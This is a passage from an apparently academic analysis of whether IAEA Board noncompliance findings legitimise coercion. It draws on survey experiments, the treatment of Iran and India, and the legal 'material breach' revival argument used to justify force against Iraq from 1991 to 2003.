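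The overlap between the list and the findings is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because governments that sponsor armed groups abroad may also be the ones that build secret reactors. The two would then overlap even if every Board member voted on the facts alone. This view also doesn't explain why Washington pressed ElBaradei so hard for the word "non-compliance", since the United States would hardly have needed a finding that only repeated what it already believed. And European governments that had refused the rogue label for years supported findings. France and Germany, which had opposed the invasion of Iraq, were among the sponsors of the 2026 referral of Iran.

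Legally, a noncompliance finding concerns one agreement and calls for one remedy. Iran remained a member of the IAEA and the UN after the June 2025 finding, with the same Charter protection as any other state. But this does not rebut the stigma theorists, because outlaw status depends on how other governments treat a state, and they can change that treatment regardless of what the resolution allows.

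The record fits something between these answers. When a powerful government already distrusts a state, a finding gives others a reason to share the distrust without adopting that government's vocabulary or motives, but it does not turn a trusted state into an outlaw. Erästö describes Iran's exclusion as "confirmed", which seems about right. Even then, the distrust spread unevenly. In the Council debates that Erästö studied, Russia and China pointed to mixed evidence and avoided condemning Iran, while Indonesia, Qatar and South Africa questioned how the permanent members read the law. It is hard to be confident about how much the findings added, because there are only six states to compare and five of them were already at odds with Washington.

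### The states that cannot be found noncompliant

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The Board has found only one of them, North Korea, in noncompliance, and it did so thirteen years before North Korea's first nuclear test.

The other eight are beyond the Board's reach for two reasons. One of the five nuclear-weapon states could in principle break its voluntary agreement, but the Board could not find it in noncompliance for making a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel are outside the NPT. The Board could act if one of them used a safeguarded reactor for weapons, but it has no authority over weapons made outside safeguards.

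Critics call this a double standard. Governments justify pressure on an outlaw by the danger it poses, but the procedure for finding a breach applies in full only to states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Most states that have these weapons are exempt, and five of the exempt states hold vetoes in the Security Council, which decides on penalties. Erästö records that Iran, Qatar and Libya raised Israel's weapons when the Council discussed Iran, and that Costa Rica and Indonesia were among those who complained that the five veto holders had neglected their own duty to disarm. Roele notes the same gap in the rogue-state literature, where India and Israel are not listed as rogues, although they should be if seeking nuclear weapons makes a state one.

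The standard reply is that a state cannot break a treaty it never joined. Iran joined the NPT and so gained a recognised right to civilian nuclear technology, whereas India never joined. This is a good reply, and it relies on the equality that critics accuse the system of betraying, since states are equal in lawmaking only if each is free to refuse a treaty.

The five nuclear-armed states inside the Non-Proliferation Treaty have a duty under Article VI to negotiate towards disarmament, but no inspectors check whether they comply and no board votes on it. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States once tested nuclear bombs, tried to take all nine nuclear-armed states to the International Court of Justice. Only the cases against the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan reached a hearing, and in 2016 the court dismissed them for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on disarmament.

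The reply is also too narrow. It explains why Iran owes a remedy that Israel does not, but it cannot explain why Iran should lose the presumption of good faith or its protection from force. Governments defend those losses by pointing to danger, and a bomb built outside a treaty is just as dangerous. A defender of the distinction can say that the breach is itself evidence of danger, because a state that promises not to build a bomb and then hides its uranium has shown something about its intentions that a state that openly declined to promise has not. Roele observes that some writers have added bad intentions to the definition of a rogue state for much this reason.

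Dangerous conduct only partly explains which states have been listed as rogues. Saunders points out that Pakistan was missing from the American list even though it had spread weapons technology and had ties to many of the states on it. That conduct was plainly dangerous, and no treaty breach was needed to reveal it. In the 1970s some political scientists used the word "pariah" for Israel, South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea, all of which were seeking nuclear weapons. The word described their isolation, not a policy of casting them out, and all but South Africa were American allies. Rawls defends unequal treatment more candidly, arguing that decent and liberal peoples need to keep some nuclear weapons to hold outlaw states at bay. This justifies possession by the possessor's character rather than by treaties, but few governments would agree to let their rivals judge their character.

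India's case shows that a state can be treated as an outlaw without a noncompliance finding, and can lose that status without giving up its weapons. When India and Pakistan tested nuclear devices in May 1998, the Council condemned both in resolution 1172, although neither had violated the NPT. The United States imposed sanctions, then waived most of them in 2001. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the states that control most nuclear exports, exempted India from its rule against supplying countries that do not have all their nuclear plants under safeguards. India had agreed to open the reactors it classed as civilian to inspectors and to continue its pause in testing, but it kept its warheads.

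## How a finding could make coercion easier to justify

Governments punished India in 1998 without a noncompliance finding, so coercion does not require one, but a finding could still make it easier. People who say that a finding "justified" sanctions or air strikes may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

### Authorisation, legitimation, information, pretext

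Authorisation is legal permission to use force, which the Council can give and the Board cannot.

Legitimation means making an act more acceptable to governments and publics, whether or not it is lawful. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without the Security Council's permission, much of the world called the war illegal but legitimate, as *Social Cues* (Chu, 2025) recounts. *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (Claude, 1966) described the UN as "a dispenser of politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do.

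Information changes what people believe about the target. If inspectors report that a state hid uranium, a government that had doubted it may now think the state is dangerous and support sanctions for that reason, even if it doesn't care what the Board approves of. Legitimation, unlike information, can also sway those who already knew the facts. A foreign ministry with good intelligence learns nothing about the target from the Board's vote, so if the vote still makes the ministry more willing to join sanctions, the change is due to legitimation.

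A finding is merely a pretext when a government has already decided to act and citing the finding in its defence changes nobody's conduct. A leader who cares nothing for inspections may still win over a doubtful ally by quoting the inspectors, so a finding can make a difference even when the leader citing it is insincere.

The public may not distinguish a noncompliance finding from authorisation to use force. Chu asked 1,000 Americans which organisations can authorise military force under international law, and only 237 chose the Security Council alone. Some of the other 763 might well mistake a noncompliance vote by the IAEA Board for permission to use force.

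### The licensing argument

The argument that findings have a licensing role, making coercion by others easier to justify without authorising it, has four premises:

1. Governments and publics see the body that makes the finding as impartial.
2. The finding turns one state's complaint about another into a complaint that many states share.
3. A shared complaint makes coercion cheaper, because allies help, neutral states object less, or voters approve.
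4. Coercing governments cite the finding because they expect that effect.

The argument does not depend on the finding having legal force. Some of its premises can also be false while others are true. If governments cite findings to win support but persuade nobody, the last premise is true and the third is false, and the finding serves only as a pretext.

### Is the Board impartial?

Most of the theory is about the Security Council. Alexander Thompson (2006), in *Coercion Through IOs* (international organisations), asks why a state as strong as the United States works through the UN when it could act alone. His answer depends on the organisation's neutrality, meaning that its members have widely differing interests that roughly match those of the world at large. He borrows the idea from research on committees in the US Congress. Other legislators learn more about a bill when a committee with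 diverse views backs it than when a committee of enthusiasts does, because enthusiasts could be expected to back it. Support from a "coalition of the willing" is uninformative for the same reason.

The Board meets this standard better in its membership than in its voting rule. Its members come from every region, but a simple majority is enough to pass a finding, so a coercer and the states that already agree with it can sometimes do so without anyone else.

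Terrence Chapman, a political scientist who also sees approval as information, stresses that people learn more from an institution's approval when it is reluctant to give it. The Board has made seven findings in 35 years, which suggests a high bar, but South Korea and Egypt escaped findings at least partly because of who they were. An observer can learn from that kind of reluctance which states the Board favors, but not whether the accused state did anything wrong.

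A bigger difficulty in applying Thompson's theory to the IAEA is that Thompson assumes governments know as much about security matters as any organisation does. On his account, the Council has no special access to the facts, so its vote is informative because of who casts it. The IAEA does have special access, which works in its favour. Its inspectors take samples inside buildings that foreign governments see only in satellite images.

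A poll that Thompson cites suggests that the public values this. In January 2003, two-thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over George W. Bush's administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons. The poll did not ask about the IAEA by name, and the trust it shows can hurt a coercing state as easily as help it, because people who believe inspectors over a president will also believe them when they find nothing.

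### Whose complaint does it become?

Formally, a finding turns an American accusation into a breach of obligations to an agency that most states have joined. Ian Hurd is among the scholars who think this kind of change matters in itself. *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* (Busby, Kafura and colleagues, 2020) summarises their view that international organisations have power because people regard their rules and procedures as proper.

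Erik Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize the Use of Force*, observes that since the Gulf War states have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would harm them. He argues that they want political reassurance about the consequences of a war, including that it will not set the great powers against each other, and he doubts that they are looking for a moral or legal verdict. If Voeten is right, a Board finding is a poor substitute for a Council resolution, because it contains no judgement about force, and Russia and China can lose the vote in Vienna and remain as opposed as before.

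Chu objects that there may be no general audience to share the complaint. In his theory, people are influenced by groups they identify with, and "the international community" is too diffuse to be such a group. His survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers, mostly support this. In the United States and Japan, NATO's endorsement of a humanitarian intervention raised public support even when the Council had already approved it. Once NATO had endorsed it, the Council's approval added little to American support. Among 1,839 Egyptians, neither NATO's endorsement nor the Council's had a significant effect on support for American intervention, but the Arab League's raised it by almost 6 percentage points.

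Chu also had pollsters ask 103 British members of parliament to choose between an intervention with NATO's approval but not the Council's, and the reverse. Forty-seven per cent preferred the one with NATO's approval and 21 per cent the one with the Council's.

If safeguards cases work the same way, the list of states that voted for a finding matters more than its official status, and a finding that passes on Western votes will mostly persuade people who identify with the West. That is a big assumption, because Chu studied only humanitarian wars, and the experiments took the atrocities as given. In a nuclear case, the main dispute is often over what the target has done, so people may give more weight to an expert body that doesn't belong to any one group.

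### What is approval worth?

Thompson thinks that going through the Council reassures foreign leaders because it is expensive. The coercer gives up some freedom of action, has to bargain, loses time and accepts scrutiny afterwards. A government with larger ambitions than it admits would be unwilling to pay all that. His main case is the Gulf War, in which the Council passed twelve resolutions before the fighting and almost forty countries contributed personnel, although American forces hardly needed them. (Iraq had just swallowed a neighbour, so a good deal of this support would presumably have come anyway.)

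A Board finding imposes almost none of these burdens on a coercer. A government that wants to bomb a nuclear plant does not have to show the Board its plans or accept any limit on its targets. A finding therefore does very little to show that the coercer's aims are modest. If it makes coercion easier to justify, it must do so by persuading people that the target is at fault.

American presidents' approval ratings usually rise for a while when they use force. Chapman and Reiter (2004), in *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally 'Round the Flag Effect*, examined these rallies in every militarised dispute between the United States and another state from 1945 to 2001. After they controlled for other influences, Council support was associated with larger rallies, by up to 9 points of presidential approval. The estimate probably depends on a small number of conflicts, because the Council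 was deadlocked for most of that period and, by Thompson's count, passed only seven resolutions under Chapter VII during the Cold War. The Council may also tend to support wars that voters would have favoured anyway.

Experiments avoid that problem by randomly assigning who hears about the approval. *Let's Get a Second Opinion* (Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues, 2011) described a hypothetical American intervention to a national sample by telephone. According to Chu, joint endorsement by NATO and the Council raised public support by 24 to 27 points. That is a very large effect, but the experiment always paired the two organisations, so the Council's share of it is unknown. *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago) later separated the UN from NATO in an experiment about a safe zone in Syria, and found that people's confidence in President Trump affected their answers.

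Busby and colleagues come closest to the nuclear cases. In 2016 they surveyed 484 members of the American foreign policy elite, including officials, congressional aides, journalists and professors, and in 2017 they put the same questions to 1,000 members of the public. Respondents considered seven reasons for using American troops, one of which was "to stop Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons". Half read that the United States would act unilaterally, and half that it would act as part of a mission authorised by the Security Council. These shares supported force against Iran (an asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level):

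| Group | Unilateral | Council-authorised | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All elites | 36% | 55% | +19* |
| Current and former executive-branch officials | 34% | 70% | +36* |
| Republican elites | 56% | 82% | +26* |
| Democratic elites | 20% | 48% | +28* |
| Independent elites | 47% | 51% | +4 |
| All public | 64% | 66% | +2 |
| Republican public | 83% | 82% | −1 |
| Democratic public | 51% | 65% | +14* |
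| Independent public | 62% | 62% | 0 |

The views of the public as a whole barely changed, while officials' views changed more on Iran than on any of the other six scenarios. These figures exclude people who could not recall afterwards which version they had read (roughly a tenth of the elites and between a quarter and a third of the public), but the results hold when they are included. Republican elites made up only 17 per cent of the elite sample.

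Security Council authorization swayed officials more than voters, but a noncompliance finding would not necessarily do the same. Respondents who read "Security Council authorized" could infer that the war was lawful, that the great powers would not block it, and perhaps that other countries would share the burden. Stefano Recchia, whose work Busby and colleagues cite, argues that American policymakers seek international approval largely for the last of these reasons, because sharing the burden calms Congress when a deployment might drag on. A Board finding neither makes a war lawful nor provides troops. Officials know this better than voters do, so they may be the least likely to treat a finding as a substitute for authorization, even though they responded most to the Council.

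Two of Chu's results partly answer this. NATO's endorsement still raised support for humanitarian intervention after he removed its effect on people's estimates of costs and benefits, which suggests that burden-sharing does not fully explain the increase. In another American experiment, he told some respondents that an intervention needed the Council's authorisation to be legal. This lowered support if NATO also opposed the intervention, but legal doubts largely disappeared if NATO favoured it. So political approval can increase support without legal permission, at least when allies approve the war itself.

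None of these studies tests an IAEA finding. They all measure how people respond when an organisation endorses a use of force, which the Board has never done. The Iranian scenario that Busby and colleagues used is also limited because they told everyone that the purpose was to stop Iran getting the bomb, which invites people to assume that Iran was on its way to having one. A finding would probably have its main effect on that belief.

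To test the effect of a finding directly, researchers could give every respondent the same account of a country's nuclear work. Some would also read that the IAEA's Board had found the country in noncompliance, others would read that American intelligence had reached the same view, and the rest would read neither. The researchers could then ask about sanctions and air strikes separately.

*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes an experiment that used a mock news report. In one version, UN inspectors discover evidence of a covert Iranian weapons facility, Washington tightens sanctions, and war follows. The report is about whether the president should end the war, which is already under way, by destroying an Iranian city with a nuclear weapon.

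Opinion polls from June 2025 are even less informative. Six days after the Board's finding, The Washington Post (2025) polled 1,008 American adults by text message. Forty-five per cent opposed US air strikes on Iran, 25 per cent supported them and 30 per cent were unsure. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *More Americans Oppose Than Support US Strikes Against Iran* reported a similar balance on American strikes from 20 to 23 June, although slightly more people called Israel's initial attack justified than unjustified. The finding evidently did not produce a majority for bombing. Opposition might have been higher without it, but the polls cannot show this because they had no comparison group, and by then Americans were reacting to a war and to their own president's threats.

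### Why would a coercer cite a finding?

Thompson argues that powerful states work through organisations out of calculation, to limit the political damage of using coercion. He quotes an official in the first Bush administration who conceded that its efforts at the UN "did not flow from lofty principles". An experiment in Japan by Atsushi Tago and Satoshi Ikeda (2015), which Chu discusses, suggests that seeking approval can help even when it is not granted. Public support for an American military action was about the same whether the Council approved it unanimously, approved it over some dissent, or failed to approve it because Russia and China used their vetoes. Support was lower when the United States had not sought the Council's approval.

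Tago and Ikeda read this as credit for effort. Chu thinks the Japanese respondents were following Britain and France and ignoring Russia and China. Either reading gives a state planning coercion a reason to take its case to the IAEA Board and then to the Security Council, even if it expects a veto there. In a safeguards case, it would already have a noncompliance finding from the Board, where no state has a veto.

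But quoting an existing finding is much easier than asking the Council for approval, which the Council may refuse in public. A legal adviser may put the finding in a letter just because it is available, and a president may mention it in a speech without expecting to persuade anyone. A citation is therefore weak evidence that a government thought the finding would help, and no evidence that the finding did help.

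### Which nuclear programmes do governments attack?

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a government attacked another state's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. They found that governments attack when they feel badly threatened by the prospect of a particular state getting the bomb, and that neither the danger of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation deterred them. This suggests that noncompliance findings do not matter a great deal to decisions about force, because if they did, attacks should depend heavily on how the rest of the world will react.

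One of the strongest signs of such a threat was a history of violent conflict between the two states. Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code in 2020 and got the same estimate for past conflict (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). This confirms the arithmetic but does not show whether the study measured fear of condemnation well, which is hard to do from outside a government.

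This result is a problem for the licensing argument, because if condemnation does not deter attackers, a finding that softens it would not make them more likely to attack. But the study provides little direct evidence about findings, since the Board had made only three by 2000. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which states have targeted nuclear facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons. Israel attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981, ten years before the Board's first finding.

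Sanctions fail if enough countries keep trading with the target. A government that wants to cut off another's oil exports or banking needs the cooperation of banks, ports and insurers in many countries, whereas one well-equipped air force can destroy a reactor on its own. If findings do make coercion easier, the effect should be stronger on sanctions than on strikes.

### Four tests for the cases

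With no experiment to rely on, the evidence has to come from what governments did after particular findings. A clear licensing role would mean that a government cited the finding, that others then accepted coercion they had resisted, and that the coercion would have been unlikely or much weaker otherwise. If the government cited the finding but nobody moved and the plans were already made, the finding was a pretext. These questions separate the possibilities:

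1. *Did the coercing government cite the finding?* The places to look are resolutions, sanctions laws, speeches and Article 51 letters. It matters what the government quoted, since a reference to "the IAEA" may be to the Board's verdict, to an inspector's report or to neither. It also matters whether the government used the finding to win support beforehand or only to defend itself later.

2. *Did others become more accepting?* Applause from states that already favoured coercion does not count. The useful evidence is a government that changed its vote, joined an embargo it had refused, opened its airspace or toned down its criticism. Even then, something else may have changed its mind, such as a new election result or a threat from Washington.

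3. *Would the coercion probably have happened anyway?* Military plans and sanctions bills that predate the finding suggest that it would. So does very short notice: Israel began bombing Iran the day after the 2025 finding, and no air force prepares such a campaign overnight. A government with its plans ready might still wait for a finding before it acts, so timing can be affected even when the decision is not.

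4. *Did similar coercion occur without a finding?* If states have bombed reactors or imposed embargoes in comparable cases that the Board had never ruled on, a finding is not necessary for that kind of coercion. This test cannot rule out that a finding helped in a particular case, and because the states differ so much in allies, oil and weapons, even a close match is a rough one.

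## Material breach: Iraq from 1991 to 2003

Iraq is the one case in which governments argued that a finding had restored a right to use force. They relied on the Security Council's finding that Iraq was in material breach of the terms that ended the 1991 Gulf War. They used this argument to justify the American, British and French bombing of Iraq in January 1993, the American and British bombing in December 1998, and the invasion led by the United States and Britain in March 2003. The Board's noncompliance finding of July 1991 played a small part in the argument.

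Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a "material breach" covers any violation of a provision essential to a treaty's object or purpose, and it entitles the other side to suspend or end the treaty. *Preemption, Iraq, and International Law*, by the State Department lawyers Taft and Buchwald (2003), cites a similar but older rule in the laws of war. The Hague Regulations of 1907 let one party to an armistice denounce it after a serious violation by the other.

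### The revival argument

Lawyers call the version of this idea that governments applied to Iraq the revival argument. Lord Goldsmith, Britain's attorney general, explained it to the prime minister, Tony Blair, in secret advice of 7 March 2003 that the Guardian later published as *Full text* (Goldsmith, 2005). It has four steps:

1. In November 1990, after Iraq had annexed Kuwait, the Council adopted resolution 678, which authorised a coalition of states to use "all necessary means" to drive Iraq out and restore peace and security in the area.
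2. In April 1991 the Council set the terms of a ceasefire in resolution 687. They included nuclear disarmament under inspection.
3. Resolution 687 suspended the authority to use force but did not end it.
4. A violation serious enough to destroy the basis of the ceasefire revives that authority, so no new authorisation is necessary.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687 (1991)* gave Iraq fifteen days to declare its nuclear material and plants. Iraq had to hand over anything usable in a weapon and accept the destruction or removal of the rest. The Council assigned the nuclear work to the IAEA's Director General and set up a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to deal with chemical and biological weapons and missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres.

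Most of the legal dispute concerns the third step, because resolution 687 does not state that the authority to use force was merely suspended. Taft and Buchwald think the word "cease-fire" implies a suspension, since one side need not hold its fire if the other breaks the terms. Lawyers at the US Justice Department pointed to resolution 678, which also authorised force to implement "all subsequent relevant resolutions", and counted 687 among them. Critics answer that "subsequent" referred only to resolutions the Council had passed between the invasion in August 1990 and the adoption of 678 that November.

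Lobel and Ratner (1999), in *Bypassing the Security Council*, use the drafting history to argue that the authority to use force had ended. A provisional ceasefire resolution of March 1991 had kept the earlier resolutions in "full force and effect", but the Council left those words out of resolution 687 in April. China and India abstained on the March resolution because it continued the authority to use force, then voted for resolution 687. The Council also rejected an American draft that would have let coalition states use all necessary means to guarantee Kuwait's border. The formal ceasefire took effect once Iraq accepted its terms and did not require Iraq to carry them out first.

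This is strong evidence of what the Council meant in 1991. But the UN Legal Counsel accepted the revival argument in August 1992, provided that the Council itself judged whether Iraq was in breach.

### The Board's finding and resolution 707

The Council imposed nuclear disarmament on Iraq before the IAEA had found any violation. In the preamble to resolution 687, it cited only "reports in the hands of Member States" that Iraq had tried to acquire material for a weapons programme. Inspectors uncovered the programme within weeks, and on 18 July 1991 the Board made its first noncompliance finding in a resolution titled *Iraq's Non-Compliance with its Safeguards Obligations* (IAEA, 1991). The five permanent members of the Council had sponsored the draft. According to Findlay, 31 members voted for the resolution and only Iraq, then a Board member, voted against.

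On 15 August the Council responded with resolution 707. In the first paragraph it condemned Iraq's violations of the disarmament terms and called them a material breach of resolution 687. In the second, it condemned Iraq's noncompliance with its safeguards agreement, citing the Board's resolution, and called this a violation of the NPT. (That wording counts against Joyner's view that a state can violate its safeguards agreement without breaching the treaty.)

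The Council therefore endorsed the Board's finding but used the words "material breach" only for Iraq's violations of the ceasefire. The Board's work gave the Council authoritative evidence that Iraq had lied, but the revival argument did not depend on it, because Iraq had broken resolution 687 directly by obstructing inspectors and hiding equipment. The argument also does not apply to other safeguards cases. Iran and Syria were never subject to a ceasefire that suspended an authority to use force, so a noncompliance finding against them could not revive such an authority.

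### January 1993

At the start of 1993 Iraq refused to guarantee the safety of UN aircraft carrying weapons inspectors and border observers. It also crossed into Kuwait without permission and kept six police posts on the Kuwaiti side of the demilitarised zone. In statements on 8 and 11 January, the Council's president declared on behalf of all fifteen members that Iraq was in material breach and warned of serious consequences.

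American, British and French aircraft bombed missile sites in southern Iraq on 13 January. The next day Boutros Boutros-Ghali, the UN Secretary-General, said the raid had a mandate from the Council under resolution 678 and conformed to the Charter. No later use of force based on the revival argument received such an endorsement.

On 17 January American warships fired more than 40 cruise missiles at Zaafaraniyah, an industrial site near Baghdad that had made parts for Iraq's uranium enrichment programme and was already known to IAEA inspectors. The breaches the Council had condemned that month concerned flights and a border, so Iraq's nuclear record explains the choice of target better than it explains the decision to attack. France said the raid had gone beyond the UN's resolutions, although French aircraft had joined an attack on Iraq four days earlier.

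Lobel and Ratner doubt that these raids are a precedent for bombing over inspections alone, because the Council had also said that the boundary was at the core of the conflict. They think the statements suggest that Council members regarded declaring a material breach as their own decision, because the Council had declared each one since August 1991.

### December 1998

By 1997 the IAEA had little left to find. Blix suggested informally that the Council could declare the nuclear part of Iraq's disarmament complete, and his official reports noted no significant discrepancy between Iraq's latest declaration and the inspectors' own understanding. According to Findlay, the American and British ambassadors then pressed Blix to "stick to the facts", and a senior US official made several trips to Vienna to dispute issues that the inspectors wanted to close. The US government feared that a clean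 nuclear report would help those who wanted to lift sanctions.

In the same period the United States and Britain repeatedly asked the Council to declare another material breach over Iraq's treatment of UNSCOM, but the Council kept refusing. Its members knew by then that the two governments would use the phrase to justify force. A research note from the Washington Institute, a think tank on Middle Eastern policy, describes a general understanding that "material breach" allowed states to act alone, and that its absence from a resolution meant the Council did not condone force.

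When Iraq stopped cooperating with UNSCOM that autumn, the Council used a different term, condemning "a flagrant violation" of resolution 687 in resolution 1205 of 5 November 1998. The new resolution did not mention force. In mid-December UNSCOM's head, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The same week, ElBaradei, who by then led the IAEA, reported that Iraq had cooperated enough for his inspectors to do their work.

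The United States and Britain began four days of bombing on 16 December. In a letter to the Council that day, which Taft and Buchwald quote, the US mission accused Iraq of "flagrant, material breaches" and said that "the Council need not state these conclusions on each occasion". Japan was the only other Council member to speak in favour of the strikes.

Lobel and Ratner argue that the Council's wording settles the matter, because it deliberately withheld the phrase "material breach", which would have ended the ceasefire. That seems right. If any serious violation were enough, it is hard to see why Washington and London had spent two years asking for the phrase. Even British lawyers had been cautious. Goldsmith later recalled that his predecessors had considered the legality of the 1998 bombing no more than reasonably arguable.

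### Resolution 1441 and the decision of March 2003

In November 2002 the Council finally used the term "material breach" again, in resolution 1441, which all fifteen members supported. Findlay credits this resolution with introducing the term, but the term dates from resolution 707. The case for war later relied on three phrases in resolution 1441. In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations. Paragraph 2 gave Iraq "a final opportunity" to comply under a tougher inspection regime, and paragraph 13 recalled that the Council had warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

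French officials had called the first expression a "hidden trigger" during negotiations. Just after the vote, the American ambassador assured the Council that the resolution contained no hidden triggers and that a further breach would return to the Council for discussion. He added that if the Council failed to act, the resolution would not stop a member from enforcing earlier resolutions.

Goldsmith's advice of 7 March 2003 sets out both readings of what the Council had agreed. On the first reading, the Council had already done everything necessary. It had declared a breach, suspended the consequences while Iraq had its final opportunity, and decided in advance, in paragraph 4, that any failure to cooperate fully would be a "further material breach". In that event, paragraph 12 required the Council to meet "to consider the situation" but not to decide anything, and the drafters had rejected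 French and Russian proposals for a further decision.

The second reading relies on the end of paragraph 4, which refers any further breach to the Council "for assessment". On this reading, an assessment would be pointless if its result made no difference. Goldsmith accepted that the first reading reduced the Council's meeting to a formality.

The drafters probably could not have agreed on a clearer text. The international lawyer Michael Byers describes the resolution as intentionally ambiguous, and defends the ambiguity as a way to preserve the rules on the use of force through a crisis that the Council could not stop. The drawback was that each side could believe it had won on the main issue.

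Goldsmith concluded on 7 March that "a reasonable case" existed for war without a further resolution, though a court might well disagree, and that a second resolution would be safer. Six days later he decided that the "better view" was that no further resolution was needed. *Advice on the legal basis for military action*, a section of the 2016 report of Britain's Iraq Inquiry under John Chilcot, traces the change. On 14 March Goldsmith's office told Downing Street that the legal case depended on "strong evidence" that Iraq had failed to take its final opportunity, and asked it to confirm that the prime minister believed it had. Downing Street did so the next day, but the inquiry could not establish Blair's specific grounds for this view.

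### Who may declare the breach?

Britain and the United States had always disagreed about this. Britain held that only the Council could decide whether a violation was serious enough to revive the authority, because the Council had set the ceasefire terms. The United States held that a breach was an objective fact that any member state could assess. Goldsmith knew of no other state that shared the American view.

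Resolution 687 offers support to both sides. The Council declared a ceasefire between Iraq, Kuwait and "the Member States cooperating with Kuwait", so the coalition states could present themselves as injured parties with a right to respond. But in paragraph 34 the Council kept for itself the decision on "such further steps as may be required". Lobel and Ratner also deny that an objective standard helps a state acting alone. Under such a standard, someone must check a claim of breach against the facts, and the accuser's opinion is not final.

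The British view is the better one. If any coalition member could declare the ceasefire over, dozens of governments could lawfully have attacked Iraq for as long as it fell short on any serious point, and few of the states that voted for resolution 687 can have meant that. But Britain did not keep to its view. By March 2003 the Council had found a breach, but it had not found that Iraq had missed its final opportunity. The British prime minister certified that himself. Goldsmith would reply that the Council had settled the question in advance in paragraph 4 and that Blair merely applied the test, but this ignores the words "for assessment" in that paragraph.

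Most official assessments since the invasion have gone against the two governments. Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, told the BBC in September 2004 that the war did not conform to the Charter and was illegal. In the Netherlands, which had given the invasion political support, a committee under Willibrord Davids, a former president of the Dutch supreme court, reported in 2010 that nobody could reasonably read resolution 1441 as authorising individual states to use force without the Council's approval. The Iraq Inquiry left the question of legality to a court with jurisdiction, and no international court has ruled on the invasion. But the inquiry called the way the British government had reached its legal view "far from satisfactory" and concluded that Britain had undermined the Council's authority by acting without majority support there.

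Some defenders of the war argue that the Council's findings help justify force even if they don't authorise it. An essay from the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, says that the Council's findings against Serbia supported the propriety of NATO's bombing over Kosovo, and that its findings against Iraq deserve "proper weight" in the same way. This is a nearly pure form of the licensing argument. It also removes the Council's main safeguard, since members who condemn a violation while opposing a war would still be helping to justify the war.

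### Why ElBaradei's report did not cancel the findings

On 7 March 2003, the date of Goldsmith's advice, ElBaradei told the Council that three months of inspections had produced no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. American officials had said that Iraq was buying aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but his inspectors had found no sign that the tubes were for anything except rockets. Documents that seemed to show a uranium deal with Niger were not authentic. The American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion concluded in 2004 that the programme had ended in 1991.

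ElBaradei's report did not contradict resolution 1441, in which the Council had found that Iraq had failed to make full declarations and had obstructed inspectors, across nuclear, chemical, biological and missile work taken together. A state with no weapons can do both, and the Council had not found that Iraq had a nuclear programme. Blix, who had returned to lead UNSCOM's successor, told the same meeting that Iraq's recent steps "cannot be said to constitute immediate cooperation".

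ElBaradei had no power over the finding of material breach. Resolution 1441 directed the inspectors to report Iraqi interference or failure to comply, but gave no legal effect to a favourable report. Findlay notes that neither inspection body ever reported a "material breach" to the Council before the invasion. Taft and Buchwald argue that this did not matter, since any member state could bring a breach to the Council's attention.

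Only the Council could withdraw its finding, and the United States and Britain could each veto a resolution that did so. The same problem had affected sanctions since 1991. Under paragraph 22 of resolution 687, the ban on Iraqi exports would lapse only when the Council agreed that Iraq had completed its disarmament, so one permanent member could keep the ban in force indefinitely by withholding its agreement. Legal scholars call this a reverse veto. It helped keep sanctions in place after the IAEA gave a nearly clean account of Iraq's nuclear programme in 1997, although UNSCOM also still had serious questions about Iraq's other weapons.

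The Board's 1991 finding lasted even longer. In 2007, four years after Saddam Hussein fell, the Council ended the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq without declaring the country compliant. Two years later, American diplomats asked how to close the safeguards case, and the IAEA's legal adviser told them the agency had no set process for it. The Board never voted on closing the case, but in March 2010 a new Director General, Yukiya Amano, wrote to the Council to praise Iraq's cooperation, and that December the Council lifted the remaining weapons sanctions.

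A finding can stand after the facts have changed if nobody has the power to withdraw it, or if those who have the power prefer to keep it. An expiry date would help, because governments that wanted to keep relying on the finding would have to win a new vote. The Council has set time limits before. Lobel and Ratner point out that in 1993 it authorised an enlarged UN force in Somalia for an initial period that ended on 31 October. But a state that is hiding weapons could try to wait out the deadline, and one friendly permanent member could then veto the finding's renewal.

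### Iraq against the four tests

The governments coercing Iraq clearly cited findings. According to *Armed Force in Iraq* (Kirgis and O'Connell 2003), the American letter to the Council of 20 March 2003 relied on the revival argument, and the British letter claimed a right to enforce the Council's disarmament resolutions. Both letters based their legal case on the Council's own decisions. By then, the Board's 1991 finding was at most distant background.

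Other governments' acceptance of force against Iraq did not always follow a Council finding of "material breach". Acceptance was widest in 1993, when the Council had used those words within the past week and the response was limited air strikes, and thin in 1998, when the Council had withheld them. In 2003 a finding of material breach was in force, but most of the Council still opposed the war, so the United States, Britain and Spain gave up on a second resolution. The scale of the force may explain this pattern just as well as the Council's wording does, since governments can accept the bombing of missile sites much more easily than an invasion.

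The finding of material breach had its clearest effect inside Britain. In July 2002 Goldsmith, the attorney general, had told Blair that war would be unlawful without a new resolution that at least found a fresh material breach. Resolution 1441 made that finding. Britain's military chiefs wanted an assurance that the war was lawful before they would fight. On 18 March 2003 the House of Commons voted 412 to 149 for a motion that quoted Goldsmith's opinion that the authority to use force had revived. Without the finding, Blair would have had great difficulty taking the country to war, although he might have found another argument.

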